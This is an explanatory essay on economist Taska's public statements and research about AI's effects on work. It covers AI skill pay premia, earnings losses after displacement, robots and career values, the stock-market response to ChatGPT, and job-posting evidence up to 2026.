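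Pouliakas and colleagues used workers' reported earnings instead of advertised pay and found that AI programmers made 4–8% more per hour than other programmers and 11–21% more than workers who did not program. They argue that job ads tend to understate the premium because ads overrepresent skilled work. This bias cannot be the main reason the estimates differ, since the highest estimate, the British one, comes from ads.

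The choice of comparison explains more of the difference between the estimates. The pay premium for AI jobs is about 5% in the American ads and 4–8% in the European survey when they are compared with very similar work, but 11% or more in broader comparisons. The British team also used a longer list of 157 AI skills and covered later years, when demand was growing fast. Only 31% of its AI postings stated pay, so its result depends on employers who chose to advertise a salary.

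A Chinese study shows how much such choices can change the result. Xiang (2026), in *Digital Skill Premia, Wage Dispersion, and Skill Complementarity*, analyzed 6.9 million postings by listed firms and first estimated a premium of 26–44%, using the midpoint of each advertised pay range. The premium fell to 1.1% when only postings with equally wide ranges were compared. That adjustment may go too far, because better-paid jobs tend to have wider ranges. Removing extreme salaries instead left a premium of 17–18%.

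These figures don't measure how much a course in machine learning would add to a worker's pay. The British AI postings listed 15 or 16 skills each, about three times as many as the average ad, and employers offered the higher salary for the whole combination.

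## What does Taska expect AI to do to jobs, and does the evidence bear him out?

Most workers will never earn a premium for machine learning skills, so they have more reason to ask whether AI will lower their pay or take their jobs. Taska has been fairly optimistic about this in public, more so than his own research suggests.

Taska gave his fullest account in an interview for Drew Fortin's series about the future of work. Fortin wrote it up in an undated article, Lever Talent's *Decoding Skills of The Future*. The article introduces Taska as SkyHive's head of analytics, but the video link still gives his Lightcast title, so they probably spoke before he changed jobs. Fortin mentions that the US had just added half a million jobs and that tech layoffs were in the news, which best fits February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT came out.

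Fortin quotes Taska as saying that AI might cause some disruption in the short term, but that in the long run "AI creates its own demand." Fortin only paraphrases his supporting arguments. Cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers, because banks opened more branches, and Taska expected something similar from AI. He also thought that progress with AI should be measured in decades, since companies have to replace old software and people tolerate fewer mistakes from machines. US banks have since cut teller jobs as customers moved online, which makes the cash machine example less reassuring than it once was.

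Taska said that employers increasingly wanted combinations of skills that had not gone together before. Fortin summarized this as technical jobs now requiring communication skills and business sense, and other jobs requiring digital skills. Taska preferred to talk about retraining rather than job losses, and he thought the biggest obstacle was showing people that retraining would be worthwhile. He said that companies' main goal is often to maximize profits and minimize costs. Fortin took him to mean that governments must use rules and incentives if they want a different result.

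Three years later, Taska co-wrote a February article for the Brookings Institution with a gloomier forecast, *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors expected AI to disrupt careers much as industrial robots had, though they saw no sign yet of major disruption and added that new technology can also create well-paid careers. They favored apprenticeships and training over rules that preserve existing jobs at any cost, such as requiring a human attendant in a self-driving taxi.

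When he joined QS in September 2026, Taska asked "what is the value of higher education in this new era" and how it needs to change, but did not offer an answer. He does not discuss catastrophic risk or AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, in any of these statements.

### Why losing a job costs so much

People who lose a job through no fault of their own often earn less for years afterward. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) investigated whether new technology was part of the reason.

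They first used Burning Glass postings to measure how much employers' demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They then used a government survey of displaced workers, which records people's occupations and earnings before and after they lost a job. Workers from the occupations where software requirements grew fastest had the largest drops in earnings.

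In a short summary for general readers, also called *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, the two economists explain that this result comes from workers who changed occupation. In an invented example, a drafter loses her job when her firm closes. Other firms are hiring drafters, but they all want someone who knows a modeling program she has never used. She takes a job at a print shop, where her old skills are still useful but the pay is lower.

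Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the decline in earnings after job loss. This does not mean that technology caused 45% of layoffs. To calculate technology's share of the lost earnings, economists have to estimate what displaced workers would have earned if their occupations had not changed, which surveys cannot measure.

This is good evidence for Taska's emphasis on skills. If the drafter only needs to learn one program, a course might get her back into drafting. But the study tested no retraining scheme, and its authors conclude only that encouraging people to retrain while unemployed may be worthwhile. It also covers ordinary software rather than generative AI, and an AI system that takes instructions in plain English might even make it easier for her to return. The study fits less well with his talk of short-term disruption, because an economy can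 adjust to a new technology long before the people displaced by it recover their earnings.

### How robots block careers

Taska's cash machine example is about the number of jobs, but his research on robots with Maria Petrova, Gregor Schubert and Pinar Yildirim is about the career prospects that jobs offer. They calculate a "career value" for each occupation in each area, which is what a worker there can expect to earn over a lifetime, including from the jobs that people in that occupation typically move on to.

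Suppose a machine operator earns $45,000 a year and has a 30% chance of becoming a $70,000 supervisor after five years. Over 20 years she can expect to earn $1,012,500 in total. If the chance of promotion falls to 20%, the total falls to $975,000. She has lost $37,500 in expected earnings, although her current pay is the same. (The economists also give later earnings less weight, which this example leaves out.)

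Petrova and colleagues used more than 18 million résumés collected by Burning Glass to identify common career moves, then combined these with government wage data. Between 2000 and 2016, rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, in 2000 dollars, but worse chances of moving up reduced it by $12,500.

To measure robots' role, they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots those industries used. Local economic problems could have affected both robot use and careers, so they used robot adoption in Europe to isolate the effect of better technology. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Lower wages explained two-thirds of the loss and worse career paths the rest. The estimate is 1.3% in the newest version of the working paper, *Career Values and Labor Market Shocks*.

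Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, perhaps because they had already invested in one career. College-educated workers lost about as much as others. Even people in industries with few robots were affected. UCLA Anderson Review's *Think Your Job Is Safe From Robots?* illustrates why with a factory that automates its welding. The welders look for work in other industries, such as construction, and compete with the people there. The less skilled workers on the line keep their jobs but can no longer hope to become welders.

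AI could do the same to office careers if it takes over the work that prepares people for senior jobs. But this extrapolates from robots, which mostly replaced manual work and were concentrated in manufacturing areas. The robot data also end in 2016, so they cannot show whether AI will create enough new careers to make up for those it blocks.

### What investors expected from ChatGPT

Taska's most direct research on generative AI is about the stock market. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang released the first version of the paper, *Generative AI and Firm Values*, without him in May 2023, and took no position on whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive. Slides from October 2023 list Taska as a coauthor. In the later version, Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and colleagues (2024) use Lightcast job postings and conclude that replacement is the main effect. The *Journal of Finance* has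 accepted the paper, according to his QS profile.

The economists had an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, score the 19,265 tasks that the federal O*NET database lists for 923 occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without reducing quality, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. Adjusting a telemarketer's sales script scored 1, researching a case as a paralegal scored 0.5, and connecting an air conditioner scored 0. Research assistants also scored a sample of the tasks, and their scores largely matched the model's.

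An occupation's exposure to generative AI is the average score of its tasks. If three of its ten tasks score 1, four score 0.5 and three score 0, its exposure is 0.5. A firm's exposure is the average for its workers, whose occupations the economists took from LinkedIn and other online profiles. In slides about the paper, Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2025) list telemarketers as the most exposed occupation, at 0.96. Among the largest US companies, IBM ranked highest at 0.49 and Starbucks lowest at 0.12.

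They then ranked companies by exposure as of 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release, and divided them into five groups. Their "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio buys shares in the most exposed group and bets against the least exposed, giving larger companies more weight. It makes money when the first group does better than the second, even if both lose value. Adjusted for overall market movements, it gained 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in total, over the 11 trading days from 30 November to 14 December.

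The gap was about as large without the technology sector, and it also appeared between firms in the same industry, so enthusiasm for companies that sell AI does not fully explain it. The gap did not reverse in the following months.

Investors might favor a firm whose workers are exposed to AI because AI will make them more productive, or because the firm will need fewer of them. To separate these explanations, the economists distinguished an occupation's core tasks from its supplemental ones. Correcting errors is a core task for a proofreader, so software that does it could replace the proofreader. Preparing manuals is supplemental for an architect, so the same kind of software would leave the architect more time for clients.

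After ChatGPT's release, occupations with about 21 percentage points more exposure had 8% fewer postings and 0.6% lower hourly wages relative to other occupations. Both declines were larger where the exposure came entirely from core tasks. Analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed firms, but neither forecast nor actual revenue clearly changed, which suggests that the extra profit came from lower costs.

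Eisfeldt and colleagues conclude that a firm's owners gained more than its workers did. That finding fits Taska's remark about companies and profit better than his belief that AI creates its own demand. But the postings they used end in August 2023, so the data could show only the short-term disruption Taska had allowed for.

### Two economists' objections

Whelan (2025) discussed *Generative AI and Firm Values* at a Hong Kong conference and asked whether ChatGPT's effect on share prices was permanent and what had caused it. A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they accept a lower return on their money. Uncertainty about a new technology can also raise prices, as some economists believe happened in the late 1990s. The two weeks also ended with a Federal Reserve decision on interest rates, which affects some kinds of companies more than others.

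Whelan advised the authors to study more events, such as the release of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, and to rely more on analysts' forecasts than on share prices. The paper partly addresses this by including forecasts, and it finds higher actual profits at exposed firms through the third quarter of 2024. But the forecasts imply that a firm with one standard deviation more exposure (8 percentage points) should be worth 6.7% more, while its share price rose only 1.7%. Higher expected profits probably explain some of the rise in share prices, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

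Another discussant, Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, suspected that the scoring method itself might produce the conclusion. If a task counts as exposed when AI lets someone do it in half the time, the measure may favor tasks that AI can take over. He saw no easy solution. He also noticed that, by the paper's estimates, firms exposed only through supplemental tasks would advertise more jobs but lose market value. That is strange if AI was making their workers more productive, and it weakens the case for using core and supplemental tasks to separate the two effects. Even so, he called the paper excellent and his comments minor.

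### What postings showed by 2026

A longer series of postings casts more doubt on the link between ChatGPT and the decline in hiring. In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), three New York Fed researchers used Lightcast data from 2018 to 2025. They measured exposure with an index from the AI company Anthropic that accounts for how people actually use AI and gives more weight to tasks they hand over to it completely.

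Postings for exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the decline began before 2022. It did not speed up after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Eisfeldt and colleagues used postings from January 2022 onward, so they had less than a year of data from before the release in which to spot such a trend. Some of the 8% drop they found may therefore have had other causes. Their finding about share prices does not depend on these postings.

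In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Federal Reserve economists also found no drop in total postings at firms or in industries that used more AI. They caution that a firm may be hiring fewer people for some occupations and more for others. This would fit Taska's view that AI creates demand as well as removing it, but stable totals could also mean AI has had little effect so far.

Wang and colleagues looked for such shifts by having a language model score the tasks in 9.4 million Lightcast postings, so a job's exposure score could change as employers rewrote their ads. The average exposure of advertised jobs rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the reduction came from firms advertising fewer of the exposed kinds of job, 39.5% from changes in the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest from the two combined.

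The second figure supports Taska's argument that workers will need new combinations of skills, since many jobs are changing without disappearing. The first fits the replacement effect in his paper on share prices better. Neither figure proves that AI caused the change, because firms were also adjusting to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

The evidence on young workers is mixed. In announcing Taska's appointment, QS cited a Stanford study that found a 13% decline in entry-level employment in the most exposed occupations. The New York Fed researchers found that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had moved roughly in parallel. These results can differ because employment falls as soon as people leave junior jobs and their employers don't advertise for replacements, while postings also reflect how often firms have to refill the jobs they keep.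 But if AI were removing the entry-level jobs that many careers start with, junior postings should eventually fall behind senior ones, and by the end of 2025 they had not.

Taska expected AI adoption to take decades, which looks too cautious for individuals. FEDS Notes (2026), a Federal Reserve series, cites an August 2025 survey in which more than half of working-age Americans said they had used generative AI. He may still be right about businesses, most of which did not report using AI in the Census Bureau's 2026 surveys. His emphasis on retraining also has some support. In the New York Fed's region, far more firms reported retraining workers in occupations exposed to AI than hiring fewer of them.

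What this means for universities is less clear. White-collar jobs, which graduates often want, had an average exposure of 40% in the study of share prices, compared with 9% for blue-collar and service jobs. QS put unemployment among recent US graduates at about 5.6% and said that about 42% were underemployed, working in jobs that do not usually require a degree. Underemployment was already around 40% long before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the main cause.
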